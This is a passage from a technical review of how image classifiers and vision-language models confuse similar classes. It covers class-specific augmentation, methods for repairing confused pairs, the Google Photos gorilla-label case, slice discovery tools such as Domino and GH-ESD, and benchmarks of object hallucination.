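| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Milder for every class (at least 60% of the image) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for classes that lose accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
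| Milder for 10 rival classes | 76.70% | 54.99% | 77.84% |
| Milder for 30 rival classes | 76.70% | 55.48% | 77.82% |
| Milder for 50 rival classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Changing the augmentation for 50 rival classes raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The gain was a little under half of what milder cropping for all classes would have given them. This weakens the earlier conclusion that treating a few classes cannot make much difference, because the effect depends on which classes are treated.

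A developer trying to improve accuracy on the class "wok" also has reason to examine the frying pan images. If the network mistakes woks for frying pans, the cause may be what it learned from those images. Crops of frying pan photographs that show only a metal rim and some food would teach it to label woks as frying pans. Changing how the wok images are cropped would not remove those crops.

The repair raised accuracy by 2.41 points on the 50 affected classes, which have 2,500 validation images, so about 60 more predictions were correct. It lowered accuracy by 0.24 points on the other 950 classes, which have 47,500 images, so about 114 more were wrong. That is nearly two new errors for each one removed, and whether the repair is worthwhile depends on which errors matter. Methods other than cropping can have similar side effects. When *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter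 Recognition* (2026) changed the training loss for chosen pairs, confusion between I and L fell slightly but confusion between G and Q rose.

### How far the cropping result extends

Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images both to choose the affected classes, rival classes and cropping strengths and to measure the improvement. Some of the 2.4-point gain may therefore reflect choices that suit those particular images. The gain was smaller with multi-label annotations, where accuracy on the affected classes rose from 70.7% to between 72.0% and 72.3%. They also didn't try weakening cropping for 50 randomly chosen classes, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on picking rivals. The results are averages over groups of classes, so they don't show whether confusion within a given pair, such as frying pan and wok, fell in both directions.

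The main experiments used ResNet-50, a design from 2015. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, showed similar confusions, and milder cropping for ten rival classes raised accuracy on its affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. But the problem may be smaller in some newer designs. Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cropping helps each class. At 99% confidence, they could reject it for 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, 0.7% with a vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022. They also found that weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, harmed some classes. Overlapping crops can't explain that harm, because weight decay doesn't change the images.

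Other kinds of augmentation also affect some classes more than others. Kirichenko and colleagues found that random colour changes tend to worsen confusion between classes that differ in colour or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extended the finding to methods that combine two training images. The right augmentation for a pair therefore depends on what distinguishes the classes. Random colour changes might help a network that relies on autumn leaves to recognise maples, but they would harm one that must separate lemons from limes.

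Few later methods choose augmentation settings based on which classes the network confuses. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) aims to narrow the range of accuracies across classes. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) picks a method for each class mainly by how many examples it has, and *Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification* (2025) sets the augmentation strength for each subgroup from dataset statistics. None of these criteria would lead someone to change the augmentation for "car" when the network misclassifies wheels.

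Cropping strengths chosen for one training run may not suit another. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet. With 30 passes through the data, the best minimum crop size was at least 25% of the image, and with 300 passes it was 5% or less. The same setting can also produce different crops in different software. PyTorch makes every crop area between the minimum and maximum equally likely, but the standard TensorFlow function produces small crops more often. With a minimum of 8%, about 30% of TensorFlow's crops would keep less than a quarter of the image, compared with 18% of PyTorch's. Chou measured only overall accuracy, but a developer who copies published settings for a confusable pair could easily get stronger cropping than intended.

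Kirichenko and colleagues recommend a diagnosis that takes less computation than training a hundred networks. They suggest training one extra model with milder augmentation and checking which classes have fewer false positives or missed images. Correcting the confusions with little computation is harder. When they trained a network with strong cropping, then continued for five more passes with milder cropping for ten classes confused with the affected ones, accuracy on the affected classes fell from 53.9% to 53.4%. They suspect that the network had already memorised the training images. If so, new images or an earlier change of augmentation policy might work better.

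## Reweighting or fine-tuning a model for a chosen pair

A developer who cannot collect new photographs or train a network from scratch can adjust the existing model to treat the confused pair differently from other classes. Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022) compared five ways of doing this in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*. Several of them had earlier built DeepInspect, which finds confusable pairs from neuron activity.

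### Five ways to adjust a model

Four of the methods fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further, so they need the training images. The fifth needs only the model's output. All five have a setting ρ between 0 and 1, and a smaller ρ makes the adjustment stronger.

Oversampling shows the model the confused pair more often by drawing images of every other class at ρ times their usual rate during fine-tuning. With ten equally large classes and ρ = 0.7, a confused pair such as cats and dogs would make up 26% of the training images instead of 20%.

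Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using the mean and variance over the current batch of images. Weighted batch normalisation adds a second batch, containing only images of cats and dogs, and gives it extra weight in the mean and variance. The training loss is still computed only on the ordinary batch. On a small artificial dataset, Zhong and colleagues found that this shrinks the region that the network assigns to the pair. Most vision transformers have no batch normalisation layers, so the method doesn't work on them.

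Output scaling leaves the model itself alone. Whenever the model predicts either class of the pair, the method lowers the scores of both:

new score(a) = ρ × probability(a)

new score(b) = ρ × probability(b)

The other scores stay the same, and the class with the largest score becomes the answer. For models that can give an image several labels, the method lowers the two scores only when the model predicts both classes.

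Weighted loss makes the pair's errors count for more during fine-tuning:

loss = ρ × mean loss over all images + (1 − ρ) × mean loss over the confused images

The confused images are those of class a that the model currently predicts as b, and those of class b that it predicts as a. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are confused. Each confused image then counts about 12 times as much as any other image when ρ = 0.9, and about 900 times as much when ρ = 0.1.

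Distance regularisation pushes the two classes' mean activations apart:

loss = ρ × ordinary loss − (1 − ρ) × distance(a, b)

distance(a, b) = √(sum over all neurons i of [mean activation of i on a − mean activation of i on b]²)

This distance resembles DeepInspect's, but it averages the activations instead of counting how often each neuron fires. The formula subtracts the distance, so training lowers the loss by making the distance larger. But a network can do this without separating the classes any better. For example, doubling every activation in a layer and halving the weights that follow would double the distance without changing any prediction.

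### How much confusion the methods removed

Zhong and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and network, all using convolutional designs from the 2010s. They fine-tuned the CIFAR networks for 60 epochs after 300 epochs of original training, and the COCO networks for 6 epochs after 12. They ran each method five times and included a control that fine-tuned the network without emphasising any pair. They counted a repair as successful if it reduced the pair's confusion by at least 25% and lowered accuracy by at most 1% of its original value.

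The table shows the average confusion over both directions. On COCO, a confusion means that the model predicts both objects when only one is present. An asterisk marks a loss of more than 1% of the original accuracy. Where the researchers reported two settings of a method, the table gives the one that reduced confusion by at least 25% with the smaller loss of accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Pair | Original | Control | Over-sampling | Batch norm. | Weighted loss | Distance | Output scaling |
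|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet-50 | Person, bus | 23.8% | 23.3% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| COCO with gender labels, ResNet-50 | Handbag, woman | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Girl, woman | 15.5% | 14.3% | 15.2% | 12.4% | 14–15% | 12.1%* | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cat, dog | 9.6% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 6.7%* | 10.0% | 8.9% | 7.1%* |
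| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Cat, dog | 8.1% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.4%* | 8.7% | 9.1%* | 5.3%* |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Cat, dog | 5.7% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 3.6%* | 6.7% | 5.7% | 4.2% |

Weighted batch normalisation reduced confusion between person and bus from 0.238 to 0.188, while mean average precision, the overall score on COCO, stayed at 0.66. This 21% reduction falls short of the researchers' standard. Weighted loss and output scaling roughly halved the same confusion and met the standard.

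Output scaling met the standard in four of the six combinations, more than any other method. It narrowly missed the standard on ResNet-18, where it lowered accuracy by 1.06% of the original value. No method succeeded on VGG-11, although Zhong and colleagues write that output scaling lowers accuracy by less than 1% in every setting. Weighted loss succeeded on both versions of COCO, weighted batch normalisation only on handbag and woman, and distance regularisation only on person and bus.

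Oversampling never succeeded. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a shortage of examples didn't cause these confusions, which is plausible for CIFAR, where every class has the same number of images. Weighted loss did badly on CIFAR because training became unstable, and the network misclassified dogs as cats in some epochs and cats as dogs in others. In a trial with ρ = 0.1, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 41% and its confusion between cats and dogs rose to 33%.

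Some of the successes may be partly due to luck. The researchers tried at least five values of ρ for each method and apparently chose among them using the same test images on which they then reported results. The evidence for this is that the original ResNet-18 has exactly the same accuracy and confusion in the search as in the final comparison. Some results also come from a small number of images. For girl and woman, output scaling reduced the errors from 31 to 21 in 200 test images.

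Repairing two pairs at once was harder on CIFAR-10. For cat/dog and car/truck together, the best repair without a loss of accuracy reduced average confusion only from 6.7% to 6.5%. On COCO, weighted loss still reduced the average for two pairs from 20% to 13%.

### Errors that move to a third class

Confusion between two classes can fall without the model classifying more of their images correctly. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for deer. The model predicts "cat", so the photograph counts as a confusion between cat and dog. Output scaling with ρ = 0.1 changes the scores to 0.045, 0.040 and 0.15. The model now predicts "deer", which is still wrong but no longer counts as a confusion between cat and dog.

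The example generalizes because multiplying both probabilities by ρ has the same effect as lowering both logits by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. So in a single-label model, output scaling cannot turn a wrong "cat" into a correct "dog". If it changes the answer for an image of a cat or dog, the new answer is wrong. It can only correct errors where the model mistook an image of another class for a cat or dog.

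CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test images of cats and dogs. With ResNet-18, output scaling reduced the number confused with each other from 192 to 142, but the 50 images no longer confused this way all received a different wrong answer. The network also made 93 more errors overall, so it must have misclassified at least 93 cats and dogs that it had previously classified correctly.

On VGG-11, weighted batch normalisation, like output scaling, reduced confusion between cats and dogs in both directions but increased confusion between them and other classes. With distance regularisation, the network no longer classified dogs as cats, but it classified more cats as dogs and assigned many images of other classes to "dog" or "frog". Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one pair's confusion meant accepting more confusion elsewhere.

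On COCO, scaling can hide correct answers as well as wrong ones. Zhong and colleagues also measured bias, which for skis is the difference between the model's confusion of skis with women and its confusion of skis with men. Output scaling with ρ = 0.5 reduced this bias from 0.25 to exactly zero. If the model reports the objects that score above 0.5, this happens because a halved probability can never exceed 0.5. The model can then no longer report a woman and skis in the same photograph, even when the photograph shows a woman skiing.

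The limit on lost accuracy does little to rule out bad repairs when there are many classes. A model that never predicted "wok" or "frying pan" would never confuse the two. With 1,000 equally common classes, this would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the repair would count as a success.

Mean average precision has a similar weakness. It averages over all 80 COCO classes, and it depends on how the model ranks images, not on which objects it predicts. Under distance regularisation, confusion between person and bus fell to 0.8%, which could mean that the network had learned to separate them or that it now rarely predicted buses. Its recall on buses would show which explanation is right.

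### Checking a repair

A sound check starts with recall, the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly, for both classes in the pair. It also counts how many errors have moved to other classes. The invented results below are for the wok matrix, with its 100 woks and 200 frying pans, after two different repairs:

| Measure | Before | After retraining | After output scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
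| Average confusion, wok and frying pan | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Recall, wok | 78% | 86% | 70% |
| Recall, frying pan | 90% | 93% | 82.5% |
| Woks and frying pans called bowls | 12 | 13 | 50 |

Both repairs halve the confusion. Retraining corrects a net 14 images, while output scaling loses 23 correct answers and labels 38 more woks and frying pans as "bowl". The developer should also check the images of bowls, since a repair that makes the model predict "wok" more often may improve recall for woks but mislabel more bowls.

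The final measurement needs images that were not used to choose the pair, the method or the value of ρ, so the developer should set some labelled images aside before trying any settings.

Output scaling involves no training and gives the same result every time, so repeated runs add no evidence. Zhong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for many of its improvements over the control. Their test gives this value when all five results of one method beat all five of another, so they seem to have counted a single result five times.

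### Google Photos and the gorilla label

In 2015, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a term that echoes centuries of racist insults. Google apologised and used an extreme form of output suppression, stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Two former employees later told The New York Times (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023) that the training images had included too few Black people and that too few employees had tested the feature before its release.

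Removing a label is output scaling with ρ = 0 for one class. It guarantees that the app will never call a person a gorilla, but it also reduces recall for gorillas to zero. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the person, because the model may output its next most probable label instead. That may be why Google also blocked other labels. In 2018 a spokesperson confirmed that the app was blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" as well, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

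The New York Times tested Google Photos in 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection contained all of them. Apple's app missed the same animals. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

The underlying model could probably recognise the animals. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, another of the company's image tools, it didn't name the animal but returned photographs of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, one of Zhong's co-authors, speculated that Google and Apple might now be able to tell primates from people but feared the damage to their reputations if the feature failed again.

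Suppression can still be reasonable when one error does far more harm than the other. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people rarely need to search for gorillas and the insult is serious. But blocking a label in one product doesn't correct the error in others. Years later, according to The New York Times, Google found during internal testing that its Nest security camera was mistaking some Black people for animals, and had to fix the problem before release.

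There seems to be no public report that Google has restored the gorilla label, and the 2023 test was of an older version of the search. In September 2024, Google introduced more descriptive searches and early access to Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini model (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). In June 2026, Shah reported complaints that Ask Photos struggled to find things such as a monkey at the zoo (*Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*). Users had the same trouble finding text in their pictures, so these complaints are weak evidence that Google still blocks any label.

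### Training on stored confusions

More recent work trains the model on its own confusions across all classes, instead of adjusting one pair. *CAPT* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a wok", and choosing the closest match. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task by training a small number of extra inputs and leaving most of the network fixed.

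CAPT begins with PromptKD, an existing prompt-tuning method, and collects the training images that it misclassifies. It stores each image under the class that the model mistook it for, in what Shao and colleagues call a confusion bank. In one dataset of pets, the model had called terriers bulldogs 30 times but rarely mistaken them for anything else. Training then works as follows:

1. For each training image, take the model's most confident class as the reference, even if it is wrong, and score every other class i as a possible confusion:

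   confusion score(i) = (1 + n(i) / N) × confidence(i)

Here n(i) is the number of stored errors linking class i to the reference class, and N is the total number of stored errors for the reference class. The method keeps the five classes with the highest scores, and a language model describes what each pair of classes has in common and how they differ. For each of these classes, the method then retrieves the stored image that most resembles the current one. A small added module extracts its overall appearance and local details. Finally, the method combines the descriptions with the retrieved images and trains the added parts to match each image with the text for its own class and not with the texts for the confusable ones.

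The score in step 1 favours confusions that keep recurring. Suppose the reference class is "wok", and the model gives a photograph a confidence of 0.22 for "Dutch oven" and 0.20 for "frying pan". If 15 of the 20 stored errors for "wok" involve frying pans and only one involves a Dutch oven, the scores are 0.35 for frying pan and 0.23 for Dutch oven. CAPT uses the stored images only during training, so it doesn't search them when classifying a new photograph.

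Shao and colleagues tested CAPT on 11 datasets, including cars, aircraft, food, textures and satellite images. They trained on 16 images per class, then measured accuracy on new images of those "base" classes and on "novel" classes that were absent from training. On base classes, CAPT averaged 87.41% and PromptKD averaged 86.96%. On novel classes, CAPT's reported average was 80.90%, compared with 80.73% for PromptKD. But CAPT's novel-class results on the individual datasets average 80.73%, the same as PromptKD's, so the gain seems to come entirely from the base classes.

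CAPT beat PromptKD on six of the 11 datasets and did worse on five when base and novel accuracy were combined into one score for each dataset. Its largest gain was on textures, where accuracy on base classes rose from 85.8% to 88.2%.

The paper's headline result is that CAPT corrected 50.72% of the stored errors. But CAPT was trained on those images, and the figure does not count any correct predictions that became wrong. If CAPT had corrected half of PromptKD's errors on new images without adding others, accuracy on base classes would have risen to over 93%. The actual rise was equivalent to removing about 3% of the errors. Building the bank from the original CLIP's errors gave a higher correction rate of 64%, but accuracy on base classes was only 73.6%, so the correction rate is a poor guide to which version is better.

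CAPT also depends heavily on the images it retrieves. When Shao and colleagues added 5% random noise to them, accuracy on base classes fell from 87.4% to 79.9%, which they describe as a marginal loss. They did not test wrong labels, but mislabelled photographs would collect in a bank of apparent errors. If a photograph labelled "wok" shows a frying pan and the model predicts "frying pan", CAPT will store this as a confusion and train the model to give the wrong answer. A developer should therefore check the labels in the bank before training.

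The choice of examples also matters. When randomly chosen images replaced the retrieved ones, CAPT's combined score for base and novel classes fell from 83.90 to 83.04, below PromptKD's 83.73. Shao and colleagues contrast their selection with the random selection in DPC, a 2025 prompt-tuning method that also builds on PromptKD. They report that CAPT processes about 2,590 images per second, 340 more than DPC, but they do not compare the two methods' accuracy.

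Other training methods from 2026 that target confusions, such as the changed loss for handwritten letters and Huang and Mayer's retraining of their aircraft detector, helped some classes or pairs and harmed others. The harm was visible because both studies reported results for individual classes or pairs. CAPT's average accuracies could hide similar harm, so a developer who adopts it for one pair would need to compare that pair's rows and columns in the confusion matrix before and after training.

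## Failures that class pairs do not show

When a model fails on images that share a property other than their class, such as darkness, its errors may be spread over so many cells of the confusion matrix that no class pair stands out.

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of buses, ten of them taken at night. The model classifies all 90 daytime photographs correctly but misclassifies five of the night ones, each as a different class (tram, train, fire engine, lorry and shop front). Recall for buses is 95%, and no confusion rate in the bus row of the confusion matrix exceeds 1%. Ranking class pairs by confusion rate would not lead a developer to these images, even though the model fails on half the night photographs. If the five errors were distributed at random among the 100 photographs, the chance that all five would be night photographs is about 1 in 300,000.

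Other failures don't appear in the off-diagonal entries of a confusion matrix. If a classifier recognises a hummingbird only by its feeder, the prediction still counts as correct. If an object's class isn't in the label list, the matrix has no row for it, so an error on that object isn't recorded.

A developer who suspects that darkness causes errors can mark the night photographs and compare their error rate with that of the rest. Slice discovery methods search for properties that nobody has thought to mark.

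### How Domino finds slices

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set two requirements for a useful slice. The model must do worse on it than on other images (by at least 10 percentage points of accuracy in their experiments), and the images must share something that people can recognise. Their method has three steps:

1. Embed. A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. It also turns phrases into lists of the same length, so that an image and a phrase with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
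2. Cluster. An algorithm sorts the images into slices by embedding, true label and predicted label. It looks for slices that give the images high values of

   P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × [P(label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]^γ

3. Describe. For each slice, the method averages the embeddings and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

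The setting γ controls how much the errors affect the grouping. At γ = 0, the algorithm groups images only by what they show, so it would put the correctly classified night buses together with the misclassified ones. A larger γ favours slices whose images share a label and a prediction. This makes the misclassified night buses hard to group, because their five wrong predictions all differ.

The subtraction in step 3 keeps the description from merely repeating the class name. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, one for "bus" and one for "dark". The slice averages (0.9, 0.5), and buses in general average (0.9, 0.1). A phrase's score comes from multiplying its numbers by the slice's corresponding numbers and adding the results. Without the subtraction, "a bus" (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.86 and "a street at night" (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.63, so the description would be "a bus". Subtracting the average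 for buses changes the slice to (0, 0.4). "A bus" then scores 0.04 and "a street at night" scores 0.36, so the description becomes "a street at night".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings in which they knew the weak slice in advance, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, the slice was rare in the training data. In others, it had many wrong labels or broke a correlation that the model relied on. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For photographs, the phrase that Domino ranked first among thousands was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

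One rival method treated each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice. On photographs, it did better than Domino's clustering when the weakness came from a correlation. For example, if a model detects birds partly by the sky behind them, its mistakes on empty skies all fall in the cell for "no bird" predicted as "bird", so that cell is already a good slice. Domino's clustering did much better on rare and mislabelled slices.

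Using the classifier's own activations instead of CLIP's embeddings lowered the average precision of the slices by nearly 15 points for trained image classifiers, though the gap was much smaller for correlations. A network that relies on the sky has to represent it, but may never have learned to represent a rare kind of image. The comparisons of hidden units in earlier sections therefore work best for finding spurious features.

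### How often the slices are real

A slice can look convincing without describing a real weakness. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of 20 images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the detector's errors. The researchers then collected up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on those images than on the class.

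Descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices, so whether a slice looked coherent made no difference. The three students who saw each slice all gave the same description only a quarter of the time.

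Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people because they select for errors. Suppose a test set has 200 night photographs, and the model misclassifies 20 of them. An algorithm that searches for groups with many errors might return 20 night photographs, 15 of them misclassified. Anyone looking at only these 20 would conclude that the model fails on most night photographs, but it fails on 10% of them.

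The remedy is to collect every image that fits the description, including those the model gets right, and measure again. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that finds all the examples that meet a criterion stated in words. Its designers see slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way to check them.

### Slices proposed by language models

Newer methods name the properties first and then look for errors. In *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), a multimodal language model proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, such as "lighting", and assigns each image a value, such as "dim". A program then measures accuracy for combinations of values. Twenty attributes with five values each give 142,500 combinations of three values, so the program saves time by dropping any group with fewer than ten images, since adding another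 condition can't make the group larger.

Chen and colleagues report about 500 error slices for CLIP. A search this large will also find weak slices by chance. If a model is 95% accurate everywhere, about 115 of every 10,000 groups of ten images will contain three or more errors and look like serious failures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, add a statistical test. Their method, developed at Apple for models that locate objects in images, starts with hypotheses in full sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model writes some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then answers whether each object fits the hypothesis, and the method converts its scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

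match = exp(score for yes) / [exp(score for yes) + exp(score for no)]

The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as examples match it more closely. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks". A confusion matrix for COCO could not show this pair, because the dataset has a class for trucks but none for dumpsters. The method rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

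The test uses the steepest trend it finds in any stretch of the data, and a stretch can be as short as five objects, so some hypotheses could pass by chance. But a stricter version that corrects for the number of hypotheses gave almost the same results (F1 of 0.78, against 0.77).

To check whether the slices were real, three experts defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of 21 kinds of segmentation failure. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices for detection. About 74% of them matched a failure on the experts' list, and together they covered 90% of the list. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, covering 71% of the list.

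These figures probably overstate GH-ESD's performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that judged the matches, also wrote the hypotheses. The researchers also replaced every prediction outside the experts' slices with the correct answer, which removed the scattered errors that produce false slices. Results on other tests vary widely. On Waterbirds, where a bird's background predicts its type, Domino, GH-ESD and two other methods all had perfect precision in their top ten images. On the hardest version of NICO++, which has more kinds of background, Domino scored 0.27 and GH-ESD scored 0.69.

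Developers can use a confirmed slice to repair a model. When Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to training images of bicycles partly hidden by people, a detector's average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after further training that weighted all bicycle images equally.

### Combining slices and pairs

A large cell in the confusion matrix may contain several failures with different causes, and slice discovery can separate them. In the wok matrix, the model labelled 78 woks correctly and 18 as frying pans. Suppose 20 of these 96 photographs show the wok from above, and the model labels 12 of those as frying pans. The confusion rate is then 60% for photographs from above and 8% for the other 76. The developer now knows to collect more photographs of woks from above, and has six errors left to explain.

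Some methods already search this way. HiBug2 prompts its language model for attributes that could blur the boundary between two similar classes. *CASPER* (2026) describes a method that works on one class at a time. It subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones and retrieves sentences that match the difference. A language model then suggests which attributes the classifier wrongly depends on, and images without those attributes become the candidate slices. For a confusable pair, a developer could use only the misclassified images from one cell of the confusion matrix.

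Eighteen confused photographs of woks are too few for a search through thousands of attributes, and the same problem arises with sparse autoencoder features. Measuring the gap between the two logits instead of counting errors would help, because every wok photograph would then contribute to the measurement. Another option is to label more errors efficiently. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which errors an annotator should check for membership of a slice. On several slices of a dataset of toxic comments, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels.

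A developer can also build a confusion matrix for a single slice. For the night buses, it would show five different wrong classes, so adjusting any one pair would correct at most one of the five errors. It also makes sense to pool night photographs from every class. With only ten night buses, the true error rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%, but 50 classes with ten night photographs each would give 500 images for measuring the effect of darkness.

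### Models without a fixed class list

CLIP has no output neurons for its classes. Its logits come from comparing the image with the text for each candidate class:

logit(class) = s × similarity(image embedding, text embedding)

The constant s is about 100 in the original CLIP. The text embedding replaces the output neuron's weights, so rewording a label changes those weights without any training.

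Suppose a photograph of a wok has similarities of 0.27 to "wok", 0.28 to "frying pan" and 0.25 to "bowl". The logits are 27, 28 and 25, and the model predicts "frying pan" with a probability of 71%. If changing the label "frying pan" to "shallow frying pan" lowers its similarity to 0.26, the model predicts "wok" instead, with a probability of 67%. Rewording a label can also increase confusion, especially when the name has a second meaning, as Dreyer and colleagues found with "crane".

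The choice of candidate labels also affects which confusions appear. If the developer adds "stir-fry" to the original list and its similarity is 0.29, the model predicts "stir-fry". The photograph no longer counts as a confusion between wok and frying pan, although the gap between those two logits is still one point. A confusion matrix for CLIP therefore describes the model together with a particular list of labels. Before retraining CLIP on its confusions, as CAPT does, a developer could check whether better wording removes them.

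A multimodal language model reads all the options together, so adding one could change how it compares the others. Confusable options make the task harder, as Kisel and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o wrong answers taken from another model's confusion matrix. If the question lists no options, the model may answer "pan", "cookware" or "a wok on a stove", and someone has to decide which class each answer belongs to. Asking about a single object at a time is one way to avoid this.

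### Confusable objects chosen for each image

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a new confusable pair for every image. For each photograph, a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, names one object that is clearly there and one that looks similar but is absent, such as a newspaper that is in the photograph and a magazine that is not. The test has four questions about each of 258 photographs from COCO, or 1,032 questions in total.

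Two of the questions ask whether an object is in the image. The other two assume that an absent object is there and ask about its position or size. In one, the absent object looks like something in the image, and in the other it is something unrelated, such as a television. An answer counts as correct if it says the object is absent or otherwise avoids accepting that it is there.

The table gives average accuracy for all ten models without step-by-step reasoning, and for the five that Wang and colleagues also tested with it.

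| Example question | Correct response | Ten models | Five models, no reasoning | Same five, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 76.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | There is none | 71.9% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | There is none | 45.2% | 60.9% | 40.2% |

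Models make far more errors on the same pair of objects when the question assumes that the absent one is there. Among the reasoning models, more than two thirds of the errors on that question involved objects that the same model had correctly called absent when asked directly. These models could often tell a magazine from a newspaper, so training them on more pictures of magazines would probably not solve the problem.

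Reasoning slightly improved answers to the direct question about the confusable object but lowered accuracy on the misleading questions. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy on the last question fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. In one case, its written reasoning included a statement that the photograph contained no licence plate and a discussion of which nearby sign the user might mean, but the model still output a position for the licence plate.

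Some of these answers may be less foolish than the scores suggest. A person asked where the magazine is might also point to the newspaper, assuming the questioner had used the wrong word. Such answers are hard to grade. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 95.5% of 200 answers, but on only 92% for the last question. When a second language model regraded the answers, one model's score on that question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%.

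The objects seem reliable, since reviewers confirmed 113 of the 114 absent objects they checked. Qwen3.5-Plus had proposed the confusable objects as absent, yet it answered correctly only 80% of the time when asked directly about them. It also had the highest average score without reasoning. The second grader ranked it first too, but having chosen the objects could still have given it an advantage. None of the models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results may not apply to their models.

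Because each pair usually comes from a single photograph, the test measures how easily a model confuses similar objects in general, not which pairs it confuses most. To measure that, a developer would have to choose a pair, such as newspaper and magazine, and ask the same questions about many photographs of each.

### Failing to see, to name or to know

When a model answers in words, a wrong answer may not come from confusing two objects. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, used follow-up questions to find out where descriptions of photographs went wrong. If a recent model left out an important object, they asked it whether there was anything at that position, such as in a person's hands. A "no" meant the model had failed to detect the object. If it answered "yes", they asked it to name the object. A wrong name was a recognition error, and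 a correct one meant the model had recognised the object but not mentioned it.

One study compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 COCO photographs and 100 film scenes showing complicated social situations. The four older models made many errors of every kind on the film scenes, while the five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none. In one of the few remaining errors, a Gemini model mistook a wall lamp for a second gun.

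This is compatible with the poor results on PVFH-Bench. A model that describes a scene can choose what to mention, and nobody suggests a wrong object to it. The follow-up questions may also have helped the models, since asking about something in a person's hands implies that something is there. The number of images is also small, so even a model with no recognition errors in 100 film scenes could have a true error rate of nearly 4%.

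Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, study questions that require knowledge as well as sight, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. They sort each answer with three checks:

1. Does the model recognise the subject? It must say "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three other names of the same general type. If it doesn't, the subject is unknown to the model.
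2. Does it answer the original question correctly? If so, there is no failure.
3. If not, does it answer correctly when the question names the subject? If it does, the model knows the fact but did not recall it from the image. If it doesn't, the fact itself is unknown.

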